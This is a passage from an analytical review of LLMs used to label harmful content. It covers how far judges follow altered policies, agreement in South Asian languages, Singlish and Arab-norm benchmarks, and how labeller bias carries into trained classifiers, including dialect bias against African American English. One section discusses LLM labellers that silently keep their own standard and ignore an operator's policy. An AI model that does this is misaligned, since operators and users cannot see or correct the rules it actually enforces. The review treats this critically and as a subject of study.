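More changes did not always make the labels more accurate, though. With neutral labels, balanced accuracy on the multilingual prompts rose from 57.5% to 68.1% under the policy on self-harm and sex. But it fell from 68.4% to 49.4%, about the same as guessing, when judges applied the strict policy to the prompts together with chatbots' replies. Across the tests of the two altered policies, neutral labels raised accuracy in eight of ten comparisons, sometimes by less than a percentage point. Part of the improvement may come from clearer instructions, because the new prompt also stated which number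 applied to each kind of content, while the original made the judge decide on a severity first.

Of the 13 judges, GPT-5.2 was consistently among the most steerable and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the least. Steerability wasn't reliably related to accuracy, so a developer can't find a steerable labeller by picking the one that agrees best with people. The newest judge came out in March 2026, and later models may follow policies more closely.

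### Would a better definition fix the errors?

Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, asked how many of an LLM's mistakes disappear when the prompt improves. They gave nine models texts from five toxicity datasets, each with its own definition of toxicity. A dataset of gaming chat, for instance, counted disruptive behaviour as toxic, whereas a hate speech dataset required an attack on a protected group. The models first labelled the texts using prompts that only named the task, then using prompts that included definitions, examples or both.

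Only 34.8% of the original errors disappeared. When a model stated confidence above 90%, the share fell to 20.8%. In a separate test, the researchers added examples, then the definition, then a request to reconsider. After all three steps, the models had corrected 18.7% of their errors.

Definitions also made some correct labels wrong. Adding a dataset's own definition changed 11.3% of the labels, but average accuracy rose only from 80.3% to 82.0%. Since every label was a yes or a no, each change either fixed an error or created one. These figures imply that the definition corrected about 6.5% of all labels and made about 4.8% wrong.

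Some of the persistent errors may come from faults in the datasets. When given a hate speech definition from a dataset of Fox News comments, the models did slightly better on the other datasets (82.6%) than when given those datasets' own definitions. That would be strange if the human labels followed the stated definitions closely. The 34.8% may therefore somewhat understate how well the models follow definitions.

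Definitions that were wrong for the dataset did change the models' labels. With narrow definitions of hate speech, the share of texts the models marked as toxic was 7 to 12 percentage points lower than the share people had marked. With the broadest definitions, it was 9 to 13 points higher. The models' average confidence stayed between 85% and 91% whichever definition they used. This isn't surprising, since a model has no information about which policy its user meant to supply, but it means that low confidence can't serve as a warning that the definition is wrong.

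These shifts and the rigidity that Alloula and colleagues found are both consistent with models that move part of the way towards a new policy. Casanova and colleagues don't report how many labels each definition should have changed, so we can't tell whether the models shifted far enough.

### Relabelling data under a new policy

Suppose a developer has 10,000 labelled posts and wants to sell a classifier trained on them in another country. The policy for that country changes the correct label for 1,500 posts, so the developer rewrites the labelling prompt and runs the LLM again. If the LLM behaves like the judges in Alloula and colleagues' test, about 500 labels change, and at least 1,000 of the 1,500 still follow the old policy. These errors are concentrated in the subjects on which the two countries differ, which the relabelling was meant to fix.

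The usual checks could easily miss this. In a random sample of 200 posts, the two policies would give different labels to only about 30. A labeller that applied the old policy perfectly and ignored the new one would still match the human labels on the other 170, for an accuracy of 85%. Relabelling the test set with the same LLM would also hide the problem.

A more useful check is to have people label posts that should get different labels under the old and new policies, then count how many the LLM labels correctly. An easier check is to run the prompt without any policy. If the labels barely change, the LLM may not be using the policy.

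*The Hidden Assumptions Behind AI Labels* (Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez, 2026) recommends asking a model to explain what "toxic" means before any labelling starts, and comparing its answer with the intended definition. Models whose explanations were closer to a dataset's definition tended to label that dataset more accurately (a correlation of 0.41 after allowing for differences between datasets). This correlation is strong enough to help choose between labellers but too weak for the test to replace human labels. The paper also advises trying several wordings of the definition. On the Fox News comments, accuracy ranged from 61.6% to 78.4% depending on the definition used.

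### Agreement in South Asian languages

Most studies of particular languages report a single figure for agreement between the LLM and people, which doesn't separate cases where the LLM misread the text from cases where it applied a different standard. The largest such study is *IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026), in which GPT-4o labelled 60,000 chatbot replies in 12 South Asian languages as safe, unsafe, ambiguous or a refusal, and bilingual annotators labelled 3,000 of them. The average kappa between GPT-4o and the annotators was about 0.64, only slightly lower than the 0.67 among the annotators themselves.

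Some of the disagreement may have little to do with harm. GPT-4o's instructions counted an appropriate refusal as safe but also included "refusal" as a separate label, so either label could be correct for a polite refusal. The annotators' guidelines had the same overlap. They also suggested using Google Translate if needed, so some of the human labels may reflect how the text reads in English.

Agreement (kappa) ranged from 0.69 in Hindi to 0.57 in Nepali. With about 250 replies per language, each figure is uncertain by about ±0.08, so part of that gap could be chance. By subject, agreement was 0.71 on harmful instructions and 0.61 on gender and caste discrimination, which fits the idea that local social harms are harder for LLMs to judge. In a separate review of 400 replies, Pattnayak and Chowdhuri found 15 harmless replies labelled unsafe and 33 unsafe ones labelled safe, including some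 that promoted caste stereotypes or medical misinformation.

Agreement can be much lower on other tasks. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reviews research on judging the general quality of replies. In one comparison, average kappa between LLMs and people was 0.49 when they chose between two replies. It was 0.31 when they scored one reply at a time, which is how an LLM labeller usually works, with especially low agreement in Bengali and Odia.

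The worst results come from Bangla (Bengali). *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?* (Hasan, Hasan and Sarkar, 2026) tested 17 models on 5,000 social media comments, and F1 was often below 45%. But the models had to choose between six labels: offensive, harassment, violence, harmful, propaganda and not hateful. Three graduate students labelled the comments by majority vote, and they labelled "Let Papon be beaten with shoes and thrown out of the BCB" (the Bangladesh Cricket Board) as "violence". A model that chose "harassment" would have recognised the hostility but been marked wrong.

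When Hasan and colleagues reduced the six labels to two for some of the smaller models, F1 improved, so the low scores exaggerate how often the models failed to detect hate. The study also had no matching English comments, so it can't show how much of the difficulty comes from Bangla. Every prompt gave the model an identity, such as a female or Muslim annotator, and switching from "Journalist" to "Not Journalist" changed 31% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's labels. The results are also hard to reconcile with one another. DeepSeek R1 Distill 70B scored about 44% on comments about gender in the main test, but above 75% in a test of different prompts on the same subject. The models are old, and the newest are Gemini 2.0 Flash and OpenAI's o1.

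An LLM labeller's accuracy in one language is a poor guide to its accuracy in another. In Alloula and colleagues' study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most accurate judge in Korean but ranked seventh in Japanese. General knowledge of a language doesn't guarantee accurate judgements either. Tiny Aya scored highest on a Korean knowledge test but was the worst judge of Korean prompts.

### What does the 94% match in Singapore measure?

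Foo and Khoo, of the Singapore government's technology agency, built LionGuard to detect harmful Singlish. GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 2 and PaLM 2 labelled 138,000 forum comments for it. The prompt explained common offensive slang, gave labelled examples and told the models to consider Singapore's social context. It therefore addressed both the risk of misreading Singlish and the local standard for what counts as harmful. The team also tried Llama 2 but dropped it because it marked nearly every test comment unsafe.

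To validate the labels, 95 crowdworkers labelled 11,997 of the comments, with three workers for each. The LLMs' safe-or-unsafe labels matched the workers' 94.1% of the time on the 3,332 comments (28% of the sample) for which all three workers gave the same label and all three LLMs did too. The workers were unanimous on just 52.9% of comments. The check therefore leaves out the comments that people in Singapore disagree about, where a labeller's standard matters most.

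Even within the 3,332 comments, raw agreement may have been inflated because harmful comments were rare. The LLMs marked only about 6% of the full dataset unsafe. Harm may have been less rare in the check, since the crowdworkers tended to mark more comments unsafe than the LLMs did, but Foo and Khoo don't report kappa, which would correct for chance agreement.

LionGuard's training data consisted of the comments whose labels the LLMs agreed on. It scored 0.82 on a measure that combines precision and recall across all thresholds, compared with 0.68 for OpenAI's moderation service. But the same LLMs had also labelled the test comments, which may account for part of LionGuard's advantage.

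Chua, Tan and colleagues (2025) measured agreement more directly in *Lost in Localization*, a later Singaporean benchmark, but on only 50 texts. They compared six LLMs with six trained experts fluent in Singlish and kept the best three models, Gemini 2.0 Flash, o3-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose kappas with the experts' consensus were 0.68 to 0.72. The team seems to have used the same texts both to choose the models and to measure their agreement, which tends to inflate the scores of the chosen models.

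The three models then labelled 1,341 Singlish texts by majority vote. Chua and colleagues translated the texts into Chinese, Malay and Tamil and kept the labels. Language experts checked the quality of a sample of translations, but a faithful translation can still be more or less offensive to its new readers than the original was.

### Can a written rubric teach local norms?

FanarGuard, from the Qatar Computing Research Institute, offers more encouraging evidence about standards. Fatehkia and colleagues had a panel of LLM judges use written rubrics to rate chatbot replies from 1 to 5 on how harmless they were and how well they fitted norms widely recognised in Arab societies. They then trained a filter on these ratings and compared it with people's ratings of more than 1,000 replies on culturally sensitive subjects.

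The filter's rating differed from a person's by 0.79 points on average, about the same as the difference between two people (0.80). LLM judges that relied on instructions in the prompt differed from people by more, 0.91 points. Matching people is not a demanding test when they disagree this much with each other, but the result suggests that LLM labels can convey a local standard reasonably well.

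Rating cultural fit separately from harm may have helped, because the judges could mark advice on eating frog meat as conflicting with Arab norms without also marking it unsafe. This explanation would fit what happened when Alloula and colleagues removed the word "unsafe" from their prompt, though FanarGuard's experiment didn't test it.

### Is a fixed standard sometimes better?

There is a reasonable case for labellers that resist some policies, because local rules can be unjust and a perfectly steerable labeller would enforce them on request. Alloula and colleagues mention restrictions on evangelising in China as an example of how standards differ. An LLM that applied such restrictions could produce the training data for a classifier that suppresses religious speech. FanarGuard's topics include gender roles and the representation of minorities, where a norm shared by most of a society may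 harm some of its members.

A labeller's resistance to new rules also protects against careless instructions. One altered policy in Alloula and colleagues' test declared any mention of self-harm safe, and many people would prefer a labeller that ignored that policy. In Casanova and colleagues' study, Mistral Small corrected the most errors when given a borrowed definition, but it also changed the most correct labels to incorrect ones.

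But today's labellers apply whatever fixed standard their training happened to produce, and nobody chose that standard for its fairness. Moderation professionals interviewed for *Content Moderation Futures* (2025) complained that supposedly global rules tend to reflect Western perspectives. Researchers in the disability study warn that the LLMs' false alarms could censor disability advocacy, in which case the outside standard would overrule the people it is supposed to protect. A fixed standard also doesn't help a labeller that has misread the text.

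Ignoring a policy without saying so is also a poor way for an LLM labeller to guard against unjust policies. If the LLM's developer considers a policy unacceptable, the LLM can refuse to label under it, and the policy's author will know that it refused. If the LLM applies a different standard without disclosing it, the resulting classifier enforces rules that neither the classifier's developer nor its users have seen.

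The argument for a fixed standard is strongest for a short, published list of harms, such as child sexual abuse and incitement to violence, and much weaker for alcohol, food or insults. FanarGuard scores harm and cultural fit separately, so an operator could keep the same harm threshold in every country and vary the one for cultural fit. It would still be unclear whose culture the second score represents, because Fatehkia and colleagues deliberately set aside differences between Arab communities. A minority in the region could therefore have its views overruled by a local majority instead of a foreign company.

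## How does bias in the labels pass into a classifier trained on them?

A classifier learns how often the labeller marks similar texts as harmful, so it also learns the labeller's errors when they follow a recognisable pattern, while scattered errors mostly average out. Turning the classifier's estimate into a yes or a no can then make an inherited bias larger than it was in the labels, or remove it.

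### What does the classifier learn?

Let *x* be a text as the classifier sees it, and *e*(*x*) the true probability that such a text is harmful. A classifier can't tell every text apart, so *x* often stands for a group of similar texts, some harmful and some not. Let *a*(*x*) be the labeller's false positive rate on these texts and *b*(*x*) its false negative rate. The share of them that the labeller marks harmful is

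*q*(*x*) = (1 − *b*(*x*)) *e*(*x*) + *a*(*x*) (1 − *e*(*x*)).

Suppose 20% of a group of texts are harmful, and the labeller misses 30% of those and flags 10% of the harmless ones. The share of texts it flags is then *q* = 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.22, where the first term covers the harmful texts it catches and the second covers the harmless texts it wrongly flags. This share is close to the true 20%, but more than a third of the flagged texts are harmless.

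Training moves the classifier's estimate *p* towards *q*, because the average loss on the group, −[*q* log *p* + (1 − *q*) log(1 − *p*)], is lowest when *p* = *q*. With enough texts and a flexible enough model, the classifier therefore learns how often the labeller flags such texts rather than how often they are harmful. If all the texts in a group are harmless, *e* is 0 and *q* equals *a*, so the classifier learns the labeller's false positive rate as the probability of harm.

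Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, prove this formula on the condition that *a*(*x*) + *b*(*x*) is below 1 for every *x*. The formula can also be written as *q* = *a* + (1 − *a* − *b*)*e*, which shows the reason for the condition. When *a* and *b* add up to 1, the last term is zero and the labels contain no information about harm. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) points out that the condition has to hold for each kind of text and not just on average. A labeller could meet it easily overall and still fail it in one dialect.

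### When do errors average out?

If *a* and *b* are the same for every text, *q* rises in a straight line with *e*. The classifier then still ranks texts correctly by how likely they are to be harmful, and only the threshold shifts. *Learning with Noisy Labels* (Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, 2013) calculates the size of the shift. Suppose a labeller catches every harmful text but also flags 20% of harmless ones, whatever they contain. Then *q* = 0.2 + 0.8*e*, so a classifier that flags texts when *q* exceeds 0.5 flags them when *e* exceeds 0.375. This is too strict, but the same standard applies to every text. Raising the threshold on *q* to (1 + *a* − *b*)/2, here 0.6, restores the right decisions.

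This correction works only if the labeller's errors are equally common among all harmless texts, and under systematic label bias they are not. *Is BERT Robust to Label Noise?* (2022) gives some idea of how much the difference matters. The study fine-tuned BERT, a small language model that developers often turn into a classifier. Replacing 70% of the labels with random wrong ones lowered accuracy by only about 10%. This can happen only with more than two classes, where the right label may still be the most common one. On a Hausa dataset labelled by weak supervision, a cheap automatic method, performance fell by up to 35% when half the labels were wrong. The gap is large, though the comparison is loose because the datasets differ.

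LLMs' labeling errors seem to be more patterned than random. In *Calibrating Pre-trained Language Classifiers on LLM-generated Noisy Labels via Iterative Refinement*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied a task in which models classify the relationship between words. About half of the LLM labels were wrong. The error rate varied a lot between classes, and three LLMs confused similar pairs of classes, which would not happen if the errors were random.

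LLMs also make some random errors, but these appear to do little damage. *Knowledge Distillation in Automated Annotation* (2024) ran GPT-4 several times on each text and dropped the texts whose label varied. Classifiers trained on the remaining texts had an F1 0.004 lower than those trained on all the texts. The smaller training set may have hidden a slight benefit from dropping the inconsistently labeled texts. More importantly, this method could not remove errors that GPT-4 made on every run.

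Averaging also needs enough similar texts. If a labeller is wrong at random on 20% of texts, the majority label is wrong about 0.4% of the time among 15 similar texts, but about 10% of the time among three. Liu (2021), in *Understanding Instance-Level Label Noise*, proves that two standard corrections for noisy labels very probably help on examples that occur often in the training data, but have a real chance of making things worse on rare ones. Even random errors may therefore harm a classifier more on a dialect with few texts in the training set.

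Large models can also memorise individual labels, and then they reproduce the labeller's mixture of right and wrong answers instead of averaging it. This is fairly easy to prevent when the errors are random. *Handling Realistic Label Noise in BERT Text Classification* (2023) cites evidence that stopping BERT's training early is enough. Stopping early does not help when most of the labels on a kind of text are wrong, because the classifier can learn those errors without memorising individual labels.

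### How can a bias grow or vanish?

Suppose that 300 of 1,000 harmless texts in one dialect contain a particular grammatical feature and, for simplicity, that the classifier's only input is whether a text has this feature. The labeller flags 60% of the texts with the feature and 2% of the others. The classifier learns these two rates as its estimates of the probability that the labeller would flag a text, and it flags any text whose estimate is above 50%.

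| Labeller flags, of the 300 with the feature | Wrong labels, out of 1,000 | Classifier's estimate for the feature | Texts the classifier flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 194 (19.4%) | 0.60 | 300 (30%) |
| 40% | 134 (13.4%) | 0.40 | 0 |

In the first row, the classifier wrongly flags 50% more texts than the labeller did. In the second, it makes no errors, although it was trained on 134 wrong labels. If the labeller flags 49% of the 300 texts, the classifier flags none of them. If the labeller flags 51%, which is only six more texts, the classifier flags all 300.

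The outcome also depends on what the classifier can detect. If it could detect only the dialect, and not the feature, it would learn a single rate of 19.4% for all 1,000 texts and flag none. It would copy the labeller's 194 errors if it could detect everything the labeller reacted to. Real classifiers fall between these cases and combine many features, so we should expect them to copy some of the labeller's bias, amplify some and reduce some.

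The labeller doesn't have to be wrong about most harmless texts for the bias to grow. Suppose the training set also has 150 harmful texts with the same feature, and the labeller flags all of them along with 40% of the 300 harmless ones. It has now flagged 270 of 450 texts, or 60%, so the classifier flags every text with the feature. With correct labels the figure would have been 33%, and it would have flagged none. (It would also have missed the 150 harmful texts, since this classifier has nothing else to go on.)

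This kind of growth also occurs in real models. In *Teacher's pet*, Lukasik, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2021) studied image classifiers that learned from the predictions of larger models. Accuracy usually improved overall, but it could fall on subgroups such as classes with few examples. They traced these drops to the larger model's errors, which the smaller model had absorbed and amplified.

### What do soft labels and lower thresholds change?

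Suppose the labeller gives each of the 300 harmless texts with the feature a 60% probability of being harmful. If the developer converts these probabilities to yes or no, all 300 texts get a "yes" and the classifier learns to estimate a 100% probability of harm for them. If the developer keeps the probabilities as soft labels, the classifier learns to estimate 60%. It still flags all 300 texts at a threshold of 50%, but an operator who notices the problem can clear them by raising the threshold to 70%. This also lets through some harmful texts.

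Soft labels can also preserve a bias that yes-or-no labels would have removed. If the labeller gives each of the 300 examples a probability of 0.4, converting these to yes-or-no labels makes them all "no", and the classifier learns no bias against the feature. A classifier trained on the soft labels instead learns to score these examples at 0.4. It flags none of them at a threshold of 0.5, but all 300 at a threshold of 0.3.

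A lower threshold can do the same with yes-or-no labels. In the second row of the table, a threshold of 0.3 would raise the classifier's errors from 0 to 300, more than twice as many as the labeller made. Giving harmful examples extra weight in training, as Cruz Filho and colleagues did, has a similar effect. If each harmful label counts double, an estimate of 0.40 rises to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.6) ≈ 0.57.

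Menon and colleagues show why one half is special. They consider a labeller whose error rate *f*(*x*) varies from text to text but is always below one half, and is the same for harmful and harmless texts of the same kind. Labels like these leave the best decisions at a threshold of one half unchanged, however much *f* varies. For any other threshold *t*, the correct cut-off on the learned estimate is

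*t* + *f*(*x*)(1 − 2*t*).

If an operator wants to flag texts with at least a 30% chance of harm, the classifier's cut-off should be 0.46 for texts on which the labeller errs 40% of the time, and about 0.31 for texts on which it errs 2% of the time. A single cut-off of 0.3 is therefore far too strict for the first kind of text. To set the right cut-offs, the operator would have to know the labeller's error rate on each kind.

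The result is also less reassuring at a threshold of one half than it looks, because a labeller that is harsh on a dialect flags too many harmless texts without missing more harmful ones. In the example with 150 harmful texts, the labeller had a false positive rate of 40% and a false negative rate of zero, and the classifier got the feature wrong at that threshold.

### Would more labels help?

More labels help only where most of the existing ones are right. Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024) measure this in *Label Noise* with "relative signal strength", which for two classes is (*q* − ½) / (*e* − ½), or zero if that is negative. For harmless texts, the strength is 0.96 when the labeller flags 2% of them, 0.2 when it flags 40%, and zero when it flags 60%.

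At a strength of 0.2, the classifier can still learn the right answer, but Zhu and colleagues' error bound implies that it may need about 25 times as many labels as with clean ones. They prove that at a strength of zero, no method can reliably find the right answer from the noisy labels alone without further assumptions. Collecting a million texts instead of a thousand would only make the estimate of 0.6 more precise. Zhu and colleagues also find that training as if the labels were correct is close to the best possible approach in the worst case.

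Im and Grigas (2023), in *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise*, also conclude that a developer needs either some clean labels or strong assumptions about the data. Lu and Smith (2025), in *Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk*, apply the same reasoning to LLM labellers. They split a classifier's error into the distance between the LLM's labels and the true ones, and the sampling error from training on limited data. Adding more LLM labels reduces only the sampling error, which may be why their classifiers stopped improving early.

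A high overall error rate in the labels doesn't necessarily make a classifier learn the wrong thing. Zhu and colleagues examined a set of photographs in ten categories that people had mislabeled about 40% of the time. They estimate that each photograph's most common label was wrong in at most 4% of cases. In the dialect example, only 19.4% of labels were wrong, but the classifier misjudged 30% of the texts.

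### Can forcing equal treatment go wrong?

A developer who suspects a bias might train the classifier to catch the same share of harmful texts in every group. If that share is calculated from the labels, this can make the classifier catch unequal shares of the texts that are actually harmful. Wang, Liu and Levy (2020), in *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise*, study labels whose error rates depend only on a person's group and the true answer. In one of their examples, every label for group A is correct and a quarter of those for group B are wrong. The classifier catches 50% of the cases labelled positive in both groups, but it catches 50% of the actual positive cases in group A and 67% in group B.

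They also tried this on census records, switching 30% of the women's labels and none of the men's. When they trained the classifier to catch equal shares of positive cases among women and men, the false positive rate rose from 53% to 78% for women and from 47% to 84% for men, so the wrong labels for women also made the classifier much worse for men.

Wang and colleagues give a formula in which the true gap between groups is proportional to the difference in their labelling error rates. The formula is unsuitable for predicting the size of a gap because its proof assumes that the classifier's output is related to the truth only through the noisy label. That assumption fits a classifier that has memorised its labels, but not one that is classifying new cases. For group B in the example above, it gives a catch rate of 42% instead of 67%. The example and the census experiment don't rely on this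 assumption, so they still support the warning.

### Filters that remove the right answers

Many developers try to clean their training data by having several models vote on each label. *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training* (Ilin, Matevosyan and colleagues, 2025) describes such a filter, built at Apple. It removes a text if the models' joint verdict contradicts the existing label and their confidence is high enough. It also removes any text labelled unsafe that the models do not identify as unsafe, with no stated confidence requirement. The filter would therefore remove a coded insult that people recognised but the models missed.

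Voting reduces errors that models make independently. If three models are each wrong on a random 20% of texts, their majority is wrong on about 10%. But if all three are wrong about the same texts, the majority is still wrong on 20%, and Ye and colleagues' results suggest that LLMs' errors overlap at least partly. Running one model several times, as Liu and colleagues did with GLM-5.1, helps even less, because it can show where the model's verdict varies but not where the model is consistently wrong.

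A filter can create a bias even when all the labels it keeps are correct. In the earlier example, 450 texts have the grammatical feature, of which 300 are harmless and 150 are harmful. If people label all of them correctly, the classifier's estimate is 0.33 and it flags none. If a panel of models then outvotes the human label on 180 of the harmless texts, and the filter drops them, 150 of the remaining 270 texts are harmful. The estimate rises to 0.56, and the classifier flags every text with the feature. Someone who audited the remaining labels would find no errors, because the bias comes from the texts that were removed.

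Some filters use the classifier's loss, on the assumption that a label the classifier fits poorly is probably wrong. Ilin and colleagues discard the 20% of examples with the highest loss when they choose data for fine-tuning a model that writes further training prompts. This rule would discard 200 of the texts in the first row of the table. It would remove the 14 texts with scattered errors first (loss of 3.9 each), then the 120 texts with the feature that were correctly labelled harmless (0.9 each), and then only 66 of the 180 texts with the feature that were wrongly labelled (0.5 each).

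Wrong labels fall from 19.4% to 14.3% of the set, but every remaining text with the feature is now labelled "harmful", and the estimate rises from 0.6 to 1. In the second row, where the labeller flagged only 40%, the same rule would remove all 134 wrong labels without causing harm.

Liu and colleagues took the opposite approach and gave their model extra training on samples it got wrong in all three attempts. If we count such texts twice, the first row improves. Its 120 correct labels become 240, the estimate falls to 0.43 and the classifier flags nothing. But in the second row the 120 wrong labels become 240, the estimate rises to 0.57 and the classifier flags all 300. Neither approach distinguishes wrong labels from correct ones in the minority.

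### Tests that share the labeller's errors

A test set labelled by the same model can do more than hide an inherited bias. Suppose the developer tests two classifiers on the 1,000 harmless texts from the first row of the table and uses the labeller's verdicts as the right answers:

| Classifier | Agreement with the labeller | Accuracy against the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Flags all 300 texts with the feature | 86.6% | 70% |
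| Flags nothing | 80.6% | 100% |

The biased classifier scores higher on the test than the perfect one. It also scores 93% for catching "harmful" texts, although none of the texts is harmful.

Human labels do not entirely solve this if a model helps to check them. For WildGuard's test set, Rao and colleagues re-examined only the items on which GPT-4 disagreed with the human majority. Suppose people mislabel 10 of 100 harmless dialect texts and GPT-4 mislabels 30, with 5 texts in both groups. The team would inspect the 30 disagreements. If it resolved all of them correctly, the test set would have 5 errors instead of 10. But GPT-4 makes those 5 errors too, so a classifier that has inherited them would be marked correct on each one. If a reviewer accepted GPT-4's label for some of the 25 texts that only GPT-4 mislabeled, the test set would contain more such errors.

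Researchers in criminal justice have faced the same difficulty for longer. Tools that estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending are trained and tested on arrest records, but police don't arrest everyone who offends and may arrest some groups more readily. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020) shows that a tool can look fair when judged by arrests but be unfair when judged by offences. *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) extends this kind of analysis to many measures of fairness and finds that realistic flaws in the data can leave the range of possible true values too wide to be useful.

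Fogliato and colleagues calculate how far a measured error rate could be from the true one, given how many labels are wrong. We can adapt their bounds to a safety classifier. Suppose 800 of the 1,000 dialect texts in a test set are labelled harmless, and the classifier flags 40 of these, an apparent false positive rate of 5%. If 50 of the 200 texts labelled harmful are really harmless, there are 850 harmless texts. The true rate is then 40/850, or 4.7%, if the classifier flags none of those 50, and 90/850, or 10.6%, if it flags all of them. A classifier trained on the same labeller's labels will probably be near the top of that range, because it has learned to flag the kinds of harmless text that the labeller marks as harmful.

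## What happened when researchers trained classifiers on LLM labels?

Classifiers trained on labels from GPT-4 and Llama 3 flag tweets in African American English (AAE) more often than tweets in Standard American English, and their false positive rate is higher on AAE. Researchers found the same pattern in 2019 in classifiers trained on human labels, so LLM labelling did not create the problem. Experiments on accuracy and on other biases have given mixed results. In one, classifiers trained on LLM labels did about as well as those trained on human labels.

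### The precedent from human labels

In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) trained a simple classifier on each of five collections of tweets that people had labelled for hate speech, harassment or abuse. They then ran the classifiers on samples from 1.1 million tweets in African-American English and 14.5 million in Standard American English. They sorted users by dialect using a statistical model that had learned from geotagged tweets and census data which words are more common in Black and in White neighbourhoods.

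The table gives the share of tweets that the classifiers flagged after training on the two largest datasets, one from 2017 and one from 2018.

| Training data | Label | AAE tweets | SAE tweets | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 dataset | Hate speech | 4.9% | 1.9% | 2.6 |
| 2017 dataset | Offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% | 2.7 |
| 2018 dataset | Hate speech | 11.1% | 6.1% | 1.8 |
| 2018 dataset | Abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% | 2.2 |

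The gaps were smaller with the other three datasets. Feminist and anti-racism activists had labelled one of these, on the theory that they would be better judges than crowdworkers. The classifier trained on their labels still marked AAE tweets as sexist nearly twice as often as SAE tweets (2.3% against 1.2%).

Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, trained classifiers on the 2017 and 2018 datasets and measured false positives. The 2017 classifier marked as offensive 46.3% of the AAE tweets that people had not labelled offensive, compared with 9.0% of such SAE tweets. With the 2018 data, the false positive rates for "abusive" were 26.0% for AAE and 4.5% for SAE.

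The 2017 classifier was nevertheless more accurate overall on AAE tweets (94.3%) than on SAE tweets (87.5%). It could be that accurate on AAE tweets with such a high false positive rate only if people had labelled roughly 88% or more of the AAE test tweets offensive. A classifier can be accurate on such a sample by calling nearly everything offensive.

The 2017 dataset's sample was skewed because its tweets came from a Twitter search for terms in a hate speech lexicon. According to Davidson and colleagues, some of those terms are common in African American English (AAE), so the search collected too many tweets in the dialect. Part of the bias therefore arose before the tweets were labelled, and replacing the human labels with an LLM's would not correct the sample.

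On tweets not selected for offensive words, the gap was smaller but still large. The 2017 classifier gave AAE tweets an average probability of 38.7% of being offensive, compared with 18.5% for SAE tweets. Sap and colleagues also ran it on tweets from 374 Black and 3,184 White people who had stated their race in a survey, and the averages were 20.0% and 13.5%, respectively. This comparison is useful because it doesn't depend on guessing dialect from vocabulary.

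### Is it the dialect or the swearing?

Natural tweets in two dialects also differ in topic and amount of swearing, unlike the matched pairs in Törnberg's experiment. Sap and colleagues assumed that the average tweet is no more toxic in one dialect than in the other. Davidson and colleagues acknowledged that they could not rule out a real difference in how much abuse their two sets of tweets contained.

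The researchers tried to narrow the possible explanations by comparing only tweets that contained the same word. The n-word spelled with a final "-a", which many Black speakers use in a friendly or neutral way, appeared in about 2.25% of AAE tweets and 0.15% of SAE tweets. Among tweets with this word, the 2017 classifier labeled 57.8% of those in AAE as hate speech, against 64.5% in SAE. But it labeled more of the AAE tweets as offensive, and counting both labels, it flagged over 99% of the tweets in each dialect. The gap disappears only because the classifier flags nearly every tweet containing the word. This mostly affects AAE speakers, who use the word fifteen times as often.

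The other word they tested, "bitch", appeared in 1.7% of AAE tweets and 0.5% of SAE tweets, and the 2017 classifier flagged nearly all of these too. Tweets with either word make up at most 3.95% of the AAE set and about 0.65% of the SAE set, so they contribute about 3.3 percentage points to the overall gap between the two sets. That gap, counting hate speech and offensive language together, is 13.8 points (22.2% against 8.4%), so the two words account for about a quarter of it. Other swear words, topics and features of the dialect must account for the rest.

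Sap and colleagues tested whether single words explained the correlations between African American English (AAE) and the harmful labels by removing the tweets that contained each word in turn. Nearly all the correlations remained. The exception was the "hateful" label in the 2018 dataset, whose correlation with AAE fell from 0.14 to 0.05 when they removed tweets containing the "-a" form of the n-word.

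Harris, Halevy and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias*, went further and changed the tweets. They trained two classifiers on human labels, one on each of the same two datasets, and ran them on AAE tweets. They then replaced the swear words in about 6,000 of the tweets with milder words of similar meaning:

| Classifier | Label | Original tweets | After replacing swear words |
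|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 data | Offensive | 96.2% | 64.1% |
| 2017 data | Hate speech | 2.5% | 1.9% |
| 2018 data | Abusive | 67.8% | 51.0% |
| 2018 data | Hate speech | 27.9% | 5.5% |

Harris and colleagues summarise this as a reduction of roughly 20 to 30%, which is best read as percentage points for a single label. The reduction applies only to tweets that contained swear words. Counting both labels together, the share of these tweets that the classifiers flagged fell by 33 percentage points with the 2017 data and 39 with the 2018 data.

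Even after the swear words were replaced, both classifiers flagged these tweets about twice as often as AAE tweets in general. One reason may be that the replacement was imperfect. When the researchers checked 50 of the edited tweets by hand, 78% had lost all their swear words and kept their meaning. Some of the tweets were also real insults that were still rude after editing, such as "Brittany dry butt".

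Grammatical features such as "finna" or habitual "be" seemed to make little difference to whether an AAE tweet was flagged. But Harris and colleagues had chosen tweets that were very likely to be in AAE, so those without these features probably had other AAE features. They also had no SAE tweets for comparison, so the result doesn't show that a classifier would treat the same message equally in the two dialects.

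It is also debatable whether removing profanity is a fair way to isolate dialect. In AAE, "his ass" can mean "him". Sap and colleagues found that Perspective, Google's toxicity scorer, gave "I saw his ass yesterday" a score of 95% and "I saw him yesterday" 6%. A classifier that flags such sentences is correct under a policy that bans all swear words, although that policy will affect some groups more than others. Under a policy against abuse, flagging them is an error correlated with dialect.

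Researchers could tell these cases apart by keeping the natural tweets and asking speakers of the dialect what the tweets mean. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025) did this for emotion, using labels from people fluent in AAE as the reference for a set of 875 tweets. A similar set labeled for harm would show how many of the extra flags on AAE are mistakes.

### Classifiers trained on GPT-4's and Llama 3's labels

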